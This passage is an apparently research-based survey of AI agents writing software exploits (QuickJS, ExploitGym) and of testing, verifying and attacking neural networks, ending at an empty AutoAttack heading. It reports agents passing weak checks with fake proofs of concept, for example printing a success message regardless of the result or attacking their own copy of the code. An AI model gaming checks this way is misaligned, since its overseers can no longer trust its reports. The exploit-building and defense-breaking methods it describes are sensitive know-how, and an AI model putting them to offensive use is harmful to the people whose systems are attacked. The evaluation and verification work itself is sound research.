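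The target was QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter with a previously unknown flaw. An agent running on Opus 4.5 had also found the flaw. Heelan set up six scenarios with different protections, restrictions and goals, such as starting a shell or writing a file. In some, the exploit could not rely on fixed memory positions or a known heap layout. The agents produced over 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

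Most of the challenges took under an hour. Heelan allowed each run 30 million tokens (the units of text that companies charge for), which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write a given text to a given file after Heelan had removed the interpreter's file functions. He had also randomized memory positions, blocked the execution of data, turned on hardware protection for return addresses and added a sandbox that prevented the exploit from starting a shell. GPT-5.2 succeeded in just over three hours, using 50 million tokens at a cost of about $50. Heelan puts the true cost closer to $150 because he was running four agents in parallel.

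AEG required these protections to be absent, and Gollum required a person to define the stages of an exploit in advance. Here, both agents first developed a general ability to read and change the interpreter's memory, then used it for the different goals. They developed this ability by reading the source code, debugging, and trial and error. An agent that works this way can test each new ability before building on it, which gives it some of the feedback that random changes to a crashing input don't provide.

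Heelan cautions that QuickJS has at most about a tenth of the code of the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times simpler. He adds that the agents used known gaps in the protections, as human exploit writers usually do, and didn't discover new general ways to defeat them. However, the way GPT-5.2 combined the gaps in the hardest scenario was new to him.

### Heelan's conditions for automation

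Heelan calls a task industrialized when an organization's success at it depends on how many tokens it can use and no longer on how many skilled people it employs. He gives two conditions. First, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help and be capable enough that using more tokens lets it cover more of the possibilities. Second, it must have a fast, accurate way to verify its solution without a person.

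Exploit writing is Heelan's ideal case. An exploit gives the attacker an ability that the program should not allow, so a test can try to use that ability without anyone having to read the exploit or understand how it works. For the exploits that start a shell, his test program waits for a network connection, runs the interpreter and sends a command that tells the shell to make that connection. The interpreter can't normally start other programs or open connections, so if a connection arrives, the exploit has worked.

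Whether the agent can do the whole search offline may also matter. An attacker can install a copy of QuickJS, crash it thousands of times and use only the final exploit on the real target. Much of the work of breaking into an organization can't be done offline, because an attacker moving through someone else's network has to learn about it while inside, and one mistake may alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan says his experiment provides less information about such tasks. He suggests watching companies that try to automate maintenance of live computer systems, where a wrong action can also do permanent damage. If they succeed with general-purpose models, attackers probably can too.

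Heelan's evidence that using more tokens produces more exploits is that he kept getting solutions to harder scenarios by spending more, until his budget ran out. But six scenarios built around one flaw can't show how fast the number of tokens needed grows on harder targets. Böhme and Falk found that in fuzzing, the resources needed grow steeply. Heelan considers the existing tests a poor guide because they use old flaws and artificial programs. He asks AI companies to spend a very large number of tokens on targets such as Firefox and the Linux kernel and to publish the number of exploits, even if it is zero.

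### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a far larger set of old flaws that developers had already fixed. Of the 898 flaws, 520 were in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, the JavaScript engine of Chrome and related browsers, and 193 in the Linux kernel. An agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It had to turn that input into an exploit that ran code with privileges the attacker shouldn't have.

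Each target contained a randomly generated secret, called a flag, that the agent could read only by running such code. Wang and colleagues had another agent judge whether the exploit used the intended flaw, and they counted a success only if the exploit obtained the flag and passed this check. In the main experiment, the agents had one two-hour attempt per flaw, with standard protections such as shuffled memory positions and V8's sandbox turned off. The AI companies had disabled the filters that normally block requests to write exploits. Wang and colleagues then turned the protections on and had each agent repeat the tasks it had solved.

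| Model | Solved with protections off | Solved again with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The protections stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's successes and about 83% of GPT-5.5's. They were less effective in V8 than in ordinary programs. Mythos Preview repeated 17 of its 38 successes in V8 and 25 of 107 in ordinary programs. The agents often got around the protections through known weaknesses, as in Heelan's experiment. Wang and colleagues reran only the solved tasks, so the last column doesn't give a score for all 898 flaws.

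Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws, or 17%, but nobody knows how many of them can be exploited at all. At least 239 can, since the agents together exploited that many, counting some longer runs. With six hours per flaw, Mythos Preview kept succeeding well after two hours, whereas Opus 4.6 had leveled off at about 15 successes within half an hour. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often ended their runs early after classifying a flaw as not exploitable.

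Failed runs make up most of the cost. GPT-5.5's successful runs cost about $23 each, but its average over all 898 tasks was $34.55. Total spending comes to about $259 per working exploit.

Success also depended on how much an agent could learn from its failures. In the kernel, some flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and a crash leaves little information. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 12, but no other model exploited more than one. In V8, the agents did better on flaws that people had reported than on those a fuzzer had found, many of which were shallow or hard to exploit directly.

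In one case, GPT-5.4 started from an input that crashed a debugging version of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the ordinary version. The agent worked out what caused the flaw and wrote a different input that made the ordinary version read memory it shouldn't. After confirming that this worked, it eventually obtained the flag. A system that only adjusted the supplied input would have had no crash to work from in the ordinary version. With the protections on, GPT-5.4 could not exploit this flaw.

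Publicly available models may behave differently. With OpenAI's default filters on and the standard instructions, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward any exploit, and the filters blocked it before its first action in 88% of cases. *Feyospace-v1* (September 2026) tested newly trained security models on ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. After training on exploit writing, a model went from triggering a known flaw to building parts of an exploit for a particular target, but it did not achieve full control. These models scored below GPT-5.5 Cyber and Mythos Preview in another comparison in the paper, so their failure does not show that the strongest systems would also fail.

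### When the check is wrong

The agents in ExploitGym captured more flags than the table suggests. Mythos Preview captured 226 and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but the judge decided that they had used a flaw other than the intended one in 69 and 90 of these cases, respectively. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the intended one. Occasionally it had decided that the intended flaw was hopeless and searched the program for another. The difference wouldn't matter to a real attacker, but it matters to a developer who wants to know how dangerous one particular flaw is, because a captured flag alone doesn't show that.

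*Ulysses* (2026) tests exploits against web applications by observing their effects, a check it describes as "mechanism blind" because the effect alone does not show which flaw was exploited. If the task concerns a known flaw, *Ulysses* also tests whether the request matches that flaw, but it accepts any real exploit if the agent is looking for flaws in general.

ExploitGym used AI judges to make this decision. Wang and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 58 runs. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. The Claude judge's two errors were both cases where it accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw. It was the only judge for the Mythos Preview runs, so a few of the 157 successes may have been counted wrongly.

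An agent can also pass a check without exploiting anything. In *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) had three models write proofs of concept (small programs that demonstrate an exploit) for 20 known flaws in Java projects. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, all older than the leading models in ExploitGym. A program passed if it finished without an error and printed a success message. In some runs it also had to execute a line of code that an automatic analysis had marked as dangerous. If a program failed, the agent learned why and could try again, up to ten times.

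The success condition was weak because the agent wrote the program that printed the success message. One proof attacked its own copy of the faulty code for unpacking archives and never called the real project. Another tested whether its attack had worked, then printed a success message regardless of the result. A third was supposed to create a file by getting a malicious command past the program, but created it by calling the program's functions normally. All three met the condition, so further attempts would not have improved them.

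When Gezgin and colleagues inspected the proofs by hand, they found 71.5% invalid. In the main text, this is the share of the "successful" proofs, but according to the abstract the inspection covered both successful and failed ones, so it's unclear what the percentage refers to. A revised version of the paper, *PoC-Gym*, presented at a workshop in June 2026, relies more on an automatic comparison. In 338 runs, 116 proofs passed the original check, but only 65 reached the code that contained the flaw. The other 51, or 44% of those that passed, could not have exploited it. This figure is more reliable than the 71.5%, and it is probably a lower bound on the share of passing proofs that were invalid, since a program can execute faulty code without exploiting it.

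The requirement to execute the marked line made the check more reliable. Without it, 87% of runs passed and 37% reached the flaw, compared with 23% and 15.5% when it was in place. The comparison doesn't isolate the requirement's effect, because the runs with the requirement also gave the agents extra guidance, and a language model chose the target lines, often wrongly.

Other researchers have run into the same problem. *AnyPoC* (2026) reports that about half the proofs of concept from ordinary coding agents didn't work or were invalid. *PoCGen* (2025), which generates exploits for JavaScript packages, requires each exploit to have a specific effect, such as accessing a file outside the permitted folder, but doesn't accept that effect alone as proof. Its validator also searches the exploit's code for signs that it produced the effect directly rather than through the vulnerability.

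*BountyBench* (2025) accepts an exploit only if it succeeds on the flawed program and fails on a patched version. This test would catch a proof that attacks its own copy of the code, because the patch would not affect it, but it works only if a patch already exists. Heelan's network connection and ExploitGym's flag need no patch, and they are harder to fake because the evidence comes from outside the agent's own program.

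A check can also reject good work. In the AI Cyber Challenge, one flaw in systemd, a basic component of many Linux systems, crashed the program only on the second run. The organizers ran each proof 100 times, but some teams' machines ran it only once and discarded valid ones. Another flaw could be detected only with a sanitizer for arithmetic errors, so a machine that checked only for memory errors would miss it.

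Patches are harder to check than exploits. An exploit has to work once, while a patch has to stop every attack on the flaw and leave the rest of the program unchanged. Zhang and colleagues had two coding agents write patches for the contest's flaws and tested whether each patched program compiled, survived the known attack and passed its ordinary tests. Experts then read the patches that passed and rejected 20 of the 53 from Claude Code and 26 of the 57 from a simpler agent. Some patches stopped an endless loop by setting an arbitrary limit on its repetitions. One patch for an image library prevented the crash but gave the edges of some pictures the wrong colors, and the library's tests did not detect the error.

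## Coverage testing and constraint solving applied to neural networks

Around 2017, researchers began to apply fuzzing and constraint solving to machine learning. The easiest target was the code that loads data and runs a model, since a fuzzer can treat it like any other program. Testing what a neural network has learned was harder. A network doesn't crash when it gives a wrong answer, and it runs almost the same code whether its answer is right or wrong. Researchers therefore needed a new way to detect failures and a new feedback signal to replace code coverage.

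### Fuzzing the software around a model

Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Summoning Demons*, used AFL to test two open-source programs, the computer-vision library OpenCV and Malheur, which sorts malicious programs into families by their recorded behavior. They report seven bugs: three in OpenCV, two in Malheur, one in libarchive, which Malheur uses to unpack files, and one in Scikit-Learn, a Python machine-learning library. AFL could not test Python code, so they found the Scikit-Learn bug by reading the source. The libarchive bug mattered well beyond machine learning because a corrupted archive could run an attacker's code on Linux and OS X.

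An attacker may prefer a silent failure, such as a security camera overlooking a face, to a crash. Stevens and colleagues searched for such failures with a method they call steered fuzzing, which makes the program crash when it gives a wrong answer. They started from a photograph in which OpenCV found a face. They made real memory errors end the program quietly, so that the fuzzer, AFL, would ignore them, and then added a few lines that crashed the program if it found no face. They did not need to change AFL.

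After 10.1 million altered versions of the photograph, AFL had produced a valid JPEG file in which OpenCV failed to detect the face. The method worked in all five trials. Detection failed because OpenCV decoded the file incorrectly, although Google Photos displayed it clearly. The attack therefore doesn't depend on what the face detector has learned, and it works on the first attempt.

The added test is less reliable than a real crash because AFL could also satisfy it by corrupting the image until it no longer showed a face. A person therefore has to check the result.

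Three bugs that allowed denial of service or let an attacker run code received CVE identifiers, but the bugs that only led to wrong predictions or groupings did not. Software maintainers marked many of the latter as problems they would not fix. One of these was a memory error in Malheur that let an attacker corrupt the data of other people's samples.

### DeepXplore and neuron coverage

AFL's record of edges is little use inside a neural network. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks. Those ten inputs executed all of the Python code in every network, so a tester relying on code coverage would have had no reason to try more.

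They proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron, or unit, is a small calculation inside the network that combines the outputs of earlier neurons into one number. It counts as activated if this number exceeds a threshold t. For a set of test inputs T and a network with the set of neurons N, neuron coverage is

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|,

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x. (The formula printed in the paper requires the neuron to be active for all inputs, which contradicts the paper's own description.) With a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs that had executed all the code activated between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons.

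Some evidence suggested that this measure reflects what a network does with its input. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, two pictures of the same digit activated about 84 neurons each and shared 74 of them, while two pictures of different digits shared 46.

DeepXplore must also recognize errors without a person labeling each new picture, so it runs several networks trained for the same task and looks for an input on which they disagree. If one network classifies a picture as a car and another classifies it as a face, at least one is wrong.

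The search begins with an input that all the networks put in the same class, c. DeepXplore picks one network, j, and one neuron, n, that no test has activated yet. It then changes the input x to raise

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x).

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n. The sum rewards inputs that the other networks still put in class c, the next term rewards inputs that network j no longer puts there, and the last term rewards activating the new neuron n. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these terms. Each term has a gradient, so DeepXplore, unlike AFL, can change the input in small steps along the gradient to raise the total.

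DeepXplore also allows only changes that could plausibly occur. It can lighten or darken a whole picture, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black patches like dirt on a lens. For Android programs, it only adds entries to the file that lists a program's permissions and components, so the program keeps working.

From 2,000 starting inputs for each network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements. Each took about a second to find on a laptop, on average. One car-steering network correctly turned left on a picture of a road but turned right, toward the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same picture.

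These results show that the search works, but they don't show whether neuron coverage helps it. To test that, Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on handwritten digits with and without the coverage term.

| Run | Disagreements without coverage term | Disagreements with it | Neuron coverage without | Neuron coverage with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
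| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% | 70.2% |

The coverage term raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues reply that the number of disagreements is a poor measure, because many may have the same cause, and that the inputs found with the coverage term were more diverse. The objection to counting is fair, since AFL produced thousands of duplicate crashes. But Pei and colleagues measured diversity by the average distance between each new picture and the picture it started from. This experiment seems to have changed only the lighting, so a greater distance would mean only that the pictures were brighter or darker, not that they revealed more kinds of mistake.

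Disagreement is also a weaker test than a crash because it doesn't show which network is wrong, and DeepXplore misses any mistake that all the networks make. Pei and colleagues consider such shared mistakes unlikely for networks built and trained independently. But in the 2017 contest on adversarial examples, pictures made to fool one classifier often fooled others, which gives reason for doubt. DeepXplore can also fail when the networks are too similar. It found no disagreement within 1,000 steps between two digit classifiers whose training sets of 60,000 pictures differed by only one picture.

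### TensorFuzz and new patterns of activity

Odena and Goodfellow (2018) stayed closer to AFL in *TensorFuzz*. They explained that ordinary coverage fails because the branches in a network's code mostly depend on the size of its matrices, which is the same for every input. They also thought neuron coverage was too easy to complete, citing an experiment by Sun, Huang and Kroening in which 25 random pictures activated nearly all the neurons in a digit classifier. Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as activated, since Pei and colleagues needed 10,000 pictures to reach 58% to 84% coverage on their digit classifiers.

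TensorFuzz randomly changes an input and records the resulting outputs of one layer of the network, often the last. It treats these outputs as a point in space and measures the distance to the nearest point from earlier inputs. If the distance is greater than a chosen limit, TensorFuzz counts the changed input as new coverage and keeps it for further changes.

Suppose the layer has two outputs, L is 1, and earlier inputs produced the points (1, 0) and (4, 4). An input that produces (1.2, 0.3) is 0.36 from the nearest point, so TensorFuzz discards it. An input that produces (3, 1) is 2.24 from the nearest point, so TensorFuzz keeps it. A smaller L makes the fuzzer keep more inputs. This kind of coverage has no fixed total, so it can guide a search but can't measure what percentage of the search is complete.

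Odena and Goodfellow compared TensorFuzz with random search in three experiments. In the first, they looked for inputs that cause a NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. They trained a digit classifier with a loss calculation that they had deliberately implemented poorly. No image in the dataset caused a NaN, but TensorFuzz found a new image that did in each of its ten runs. Random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 tries each.

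Searching for NaNs is the closest of the three to ordinary fuzzing. A NaN is wrong in almost any network, just as a memory error is wrong in any C program, and a fuzzer can detect it without knowing the right answer. Odena and Goodfellow point out that there is no obvious way to use gradients here, because no number measures how close an ordinary output is to a NaN. The fuzzer therefore uses coverage to guide its search.

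In the second experiment, they reduced the precision of a digit classifier from 32 bits to 16, as engineers do to save memory. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test pictures. TensorFuzz then changed pictures by up to 0.4 per pixel, which they say leaves nearly every digit recognizable. For about 70% of the pictures they tried, it found a changed picture on which the two versions disagreed, while random search found none. The third experiment used a small language model trained on Shakespeare. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got it to produce six of ten forbidden words, compared with one for random search.

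The language model result comes from one run of each method, which the comparison of AFL and AFLFast showed to be weak evidence. The 16-bit result is stronger, but random search is easy to beat. DeepXplore had already found disagreements between networks by following gradients, but Odena and Goodfellow did not compare TensorFuzz with a gradient search.

### Why full neuron coverage can miss errors

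A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a network has one input, x, and should raise an alarm whenever x is more than 2 away from zero. It has two ReLUs (rectified linear units), a common type of neuron that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. One receives x and the other −x. The network adds their outputs to get x's distance from zero. But training went slightly wrong, so the network raises the alarm only if this distance is above 3.

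A tester tries x = 1 and x = −1. The network correctly raises no alarm both times, and each input activates a different neuron, so neuron coverage is 100%. At x = 2.5, the network should raise an alarm but doesn't. This input activates the same neuron as x = 1, so it adds no coverage and a fuzzer guided by coverage would not prioritize it.

Code coverage can miss errors in this way too, as in the buffer example with x and y, where two harmless inputs executed every line. But low code coverage is a definite warning, because a test can't reveal a bug in a line it never runs. A network makes almost the same calculations for every input, so it has no unvisited branch that could contain a bug. Its mistakes come from the combined values of many neurons, and those values can change the answer without activating any neuron that earlier tests didn't.

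Neuron coverage can miss the error in Pei and colleagues' own example, because it counts each neuron separately. They imagine a network that mistakes a clown's face for a car, and they point out that ordinary tests seldom activate the neurons for "nose" and "red" together. But a picture of an ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a picture of a red car activates the red one, so those two pictures would cover both neurons without revealing the error.

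### Experiments on coverage criteria

Researchers soon proposed finer measures of coverage. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. With 1,000 sections per neuron, a network of 268 neurons has 268,000 sections to cover. Another counts pairs of neurons in neighboring layers. A pair is covered if both neurons change sign between two inputs while every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its sign.

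Finer coverage measures are harder to complete, but they don't necessarily reveal more errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short paper with preliminary experiments, reports that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space, while natural pictures are sparse in it. A fuzzer that reaches a new region may well find errors there, but it could also have found some in regions it had already visited. The paper suggests that earlier successes came from searching for adversarial examples and not from high coverage. DeepXplore's results without its coverage term are consistent with this.

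Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 networks of various designs on two standard sets of small images. For each network, they made adversarial examples with three attacks and retrained it separately on the examples from each attack, which gave 75 more networks. They then calculated eight coverage measures, two robustness measures, and 15 other measures of attack and defense. One of the robustness measures estimates the smallest change to an image that could make the network misclassify it. The calculations took 4,150 hours of GPU time.

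They compared the measures using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the networks in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. They found only limited correlation between coverage and robustness, and concluded that raising coverage doesn't make a network more robust.

The method does not fully support the conclusion. Comparing networks can show whether those with higher coverage are also more robust, but not how raising one network's coverage would affect its robustness. Dong and colleagues also retrained their networks on inputs from ordinary attacks rather than from a coverage-guided fuzzer. Still, the comparison gives little support to many researchers' assumption that higher coverage goes with greater robustness.

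Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, added a term that rewards neuron coverage to two well-known attacks on image classifiers, then examined the inputs that the attacks produced. In most of their settings, higher coverage went with fewer errors found, less natural pictures and a stronger bias toward certain wrong labels. This is better evidence against neuron coverage as a goal, because they raised coverage deliberately and observed the effect. It also agrees with DeepXplore's smaller experiment.

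Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared coverage with gradients as a guide for generating test inputs in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. According to a summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that DeepHunter, a fuzzer guided by the finer coverage measures, was less effective than projected gradient descent. Retraining on DeepHunter's inputs raised coverage without a matching improvement in the networks' quality.

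Supporters of coverage testing have mostly responded with new measures. One approach assesses how surprising an input is by comparing the neurons' outputs with those from the training data. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) measures which parts of a network matter most and uses them to judge how varied a set of tests is. It reports that this helps engineers build more robust systems. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates six structural measures.

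The dispute continues. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still argues from the analogy with software, where executing more statements makes a test more likely to expose a problem. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews a more recent measure that accounts for the distribution of each layer's outputs.

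Coverage helped AFL so much because the only alternative was blind mutation. Researchers may still find a better coverage measure for neural networks, but gradients are already available there and relate directly to getting a wrong answer. Coverage is more promising where gradients don't help, as with the NaN errors.

### A network as a formula

In one respect, constraint solving suits neural networks better than ordinary programs, because a simple network is a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, plus a ReLU at each neuron, with none of the loops, memory and system calls that a symbolic execution tool has to deal with. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used this simpler structure in *Reluplex* to prove statements about whole networks.

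A ReLU with input b and output f satisfies one of two linear conditions:

either b ≥ 0 and f = b, or b ≤ 0 and f = 0.

Fixing one of these cases for every neuron makes the network linear, so a solver can handle it quickly. The alarm network has two ReLUs and therefore four combinations. To find out whether any x above 2 fails to raise the alarm, the tester has the solver look for an x with x > 2 and y ≤ 3, where y is the sum of the two outputs.

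| Neuron receiving x | Neuron receiving −x | What follows | Is x > 2 and y ≤ 3 possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | x ≥ 0 and y = x | Yes, for example x = 2.5 |
| Inactive | Active | x ≤ 0 and y = −x | No |
| Active | Active | x = 0 and y = 0 | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | x = 0 and y = 0 | No |

The solver finds the error that full neuron coverage missed. If the designer corrects the alarm threshold to 2, the solver searches for values with x > 2 and y ≤ 2 and finds none in any of the four cases. This proves that the alarm works for every x above 2, including untested values.

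Katz and colleagues explain their method with a network of the same form. They say it returns its input unchanged, but with the weights they give, it does so only for non-negative inputs.

Trying every combination soon becomes impossible, as with path explosion in programs. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 combinations, a 91-digit number. The Reluplex tool therefore postpones the choice. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear conditions, by temporarily allowing a ReLU's input and output to contradict each other.

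In the alarm example, the tool could start with every number at zero, which violates x > 2. It raises x to 2.5, so the neurons receive 2.5 and −2.5. The first neuron's output is still 0, which is wrong for an input of 2.5, so the tool raises that output to 2.5. The second neuron's output of 0 is already correct. The sum is now 2.5, which is below 3, so every condition holds, and the tool has found the answer without splitting the problem into cases.

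If the tool has to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem in two and tries each case. It also tracks the range of values each neuron can receive. If a neuron's input can only be positive, the tool treats that neuron as active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons settled all the others.

### The limit on solving

These shortcuts can't help in every case. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its input and output. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but no known method always finds one quickly. A fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them.

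Checking is easy here, because it only takes one run of the network. To show that finding an answer is hard, the proof turns a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to make all of them true at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough for a clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

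y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If at least one of the three terms is 1, y is 1; otherwise it is 0. For "not C", the network first calculates 1 − C. It then adds up the results for all n clauses, and the total can equal n only if every clause is true. Anyone who could always find an input that gives this total could solve any 3-SAT formula. The full proof adds more ReLUs that keep each input close to 0 or 1.

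This result concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested 45 networks from a prototype system for preventing collisions between drones and other aircraft. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and five possible outputs, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Each had 300 ReLUs in six layers, while earlier network verification tools had handled only about 10 to 20 neurons.

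Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems, each with a four-hour limit. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear problems, solved three, and none of the four general constraint solvers solved more than two. Harder problems took far longer. One was to determine whether the score for "clear of conflict" always stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in a total of about 110 hours, and ran out of time on the other four.

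Reluplex also found an input on which one network gave different advice from the table of correct answers it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues also specified that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks. The developers decided that this behavior was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The violations were real, but the developers did not need the networks to satisfy the property that Reluplex tested.

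The aircraft networks were much smaller than image classifiers of the same period. The largest network that Pei and colleagues tested had 94,059 neurons by their count, over 300 times as many. Odena and Goodfellow wrote in 2018 that Reluplex required too much computation for networks of the sizes used in practice. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the method to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

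### What a proof covers

For adversarial examples, the statement to prove is usually local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input whose values each differ from those of x by at most a limit δ. The solver looks for an input within that limit that the network labels differently, which would be an adversarial example. If the solver proves that none exists, no attack within the limit can succeed on x, however much feedback or computing power the attacker has.

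Katz and colleagues tried five values of δ at each of five points on one aircraft network. At one point, Reluplex found adversarial examples for δ = 0.05 and above, and proved that there were none for δ = 0.025. At another, it proved robustness for all five values. That proof took six seconds for the smallest value, 0.01, and about four hours for the largest, 0.1, because a larger region around the point leaves more neurons that could be either active or inactive.

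Each proof covers the neighborhood of a single input. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover another photograph of the same sign, or a larger change to the first. It shows only that the label stays the same within that neighborhood, though the label itself may be wrong. Katz and colleagues describe a global version, which compares two copies of the network on all pairs of similar inputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region, and they could prove it only for small networks.

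Even a local proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In a common 32-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 1, because the format can't hold 100,000,001. A network makes thousands or millions of additions, and if the scores for two labels are nearly equal, rounding can determine which is higher.

Reluplex also rounds its calculations, because exact calculation would be at least ten times slower. It checks the accumulated error after every 5,000 of its main steps and recalculates if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues say these checks increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee they are right.

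Rounding is less of a problem when the solver finds an adversarial example, because anyone can run the network on it and see whether the label changes. AEG likewise checked its exploits by running them. A single run can't verify a claim that no adversarial example exists. For such claims, Katz and colleagues suggest repeating the critical steps in exact arithmetic, or having the solver write out a proof that another program can check.

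Even an exact proof would describe an idealized network. Odena and Goodfellow point out that Reluplex treats matrix multiplication as perfectly linear, which it is not on a real computer, and that training can even exploit the difference. A proof may therefore fail for the program that people run, and it may stop applying when engineers change the precision. The 32-bit and 16-bit digit classifiers agreed on all 10,000 test pictures, but TensorFuzz found disagreements near most of the pictures it tried, so a proof for one version could not simply be reused for the other.

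## Automated attacks on defended image classifiers

Constraint solvers can prove robustness only for small networks, so developers usually test image defenses by attacking them. A program can easily check whether each attempt succeeds, yet researchers have repeatedly broken published defenses that survived their developers' own attacks. The developers' attacks often failed because they relied on poor feedback, and much of the work on automating attacks has been to find a better source of feedback for each defense.

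### Projected gradient descent

The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Athalye and Carlini used against the denoiser from the 2017 contest. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the usual version. It starts from a random point within the permitted distance of the picture and repeats this step:

x_{i+1} = Proj(x_i + α · sign(∇L(x_i, y))).

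Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so every color value moves up or down by the same amount, α. Proj moves any value past the limit back to the limit. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, it follows the gradient upward to raise the loss.

Suppose one color value starts at 0.500, the limit on its change is 8/255 (about 0.031) and each step is 2/255. If the gradient stays positive, the value reaches 0.531 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 0.539, so the projection puts it back at 0.531.

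### Gradient masking

PGD fails if the gradient is zero or points in a useless direction, and this can happen even when adversarial examples are plentiful. One cause is a classifier that is too confident. A classifier calculates a score z for each label and converts the scores to probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the true label's probability. With only two labels, its gradient is

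∇L = p_wrong · ∇(z_wrong − z_right),

where p_wrong is the probability of the wrong label. If the scores are 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", and the picture shows a cat, p_wrong is about 0.12. Now suppose the developer multiplies all scores by 100. The classifier still gives every picture the same label as before, but p_wrong is now about 10^−87. That is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer rounds it to zero and PGD has no direction to move in.

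Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that almost every entry of one published defense's gradient was zero, and that PGD achieved very little against it. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work much better.

Other defenses contain a step that has no useful gradient. The k-winners-take-all defense keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer's outputs are 0.90, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10, and k is 2. The layer passes on the first two. If a tiny change to the picture raises the third output to 0.81, the layer passes on the third instead of the second, and the input to the rest of the network jumps. The gradient at the original picture does not reflect such jumps, which is the effect the developers intended.

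Randomness can also make gradients unreliable. If a defense rotates each picture by a random angle, a gradient calculated for one angle may be wrong for the next.

Tramèr and colleagues summarize remedies for both problems that Anish Athalye and coauthors introduced in 2018. For a step without a useful gradient, the attacker runs the real classifier forward but calculates the gradient as if that step were a smoother function. If the step cleans up the picture, the attacker can often treat it as returning the picture unchanged. As with a fuzzer that bypasses a checksum, the attacker searches with an easier version of the target and tests the result on the real one. For a random defense, the attacker averages the gradients from many runs. Tramèr and colleagues warn that the first remedy works only if the original step is already almost differentiable.

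### AutoAttack

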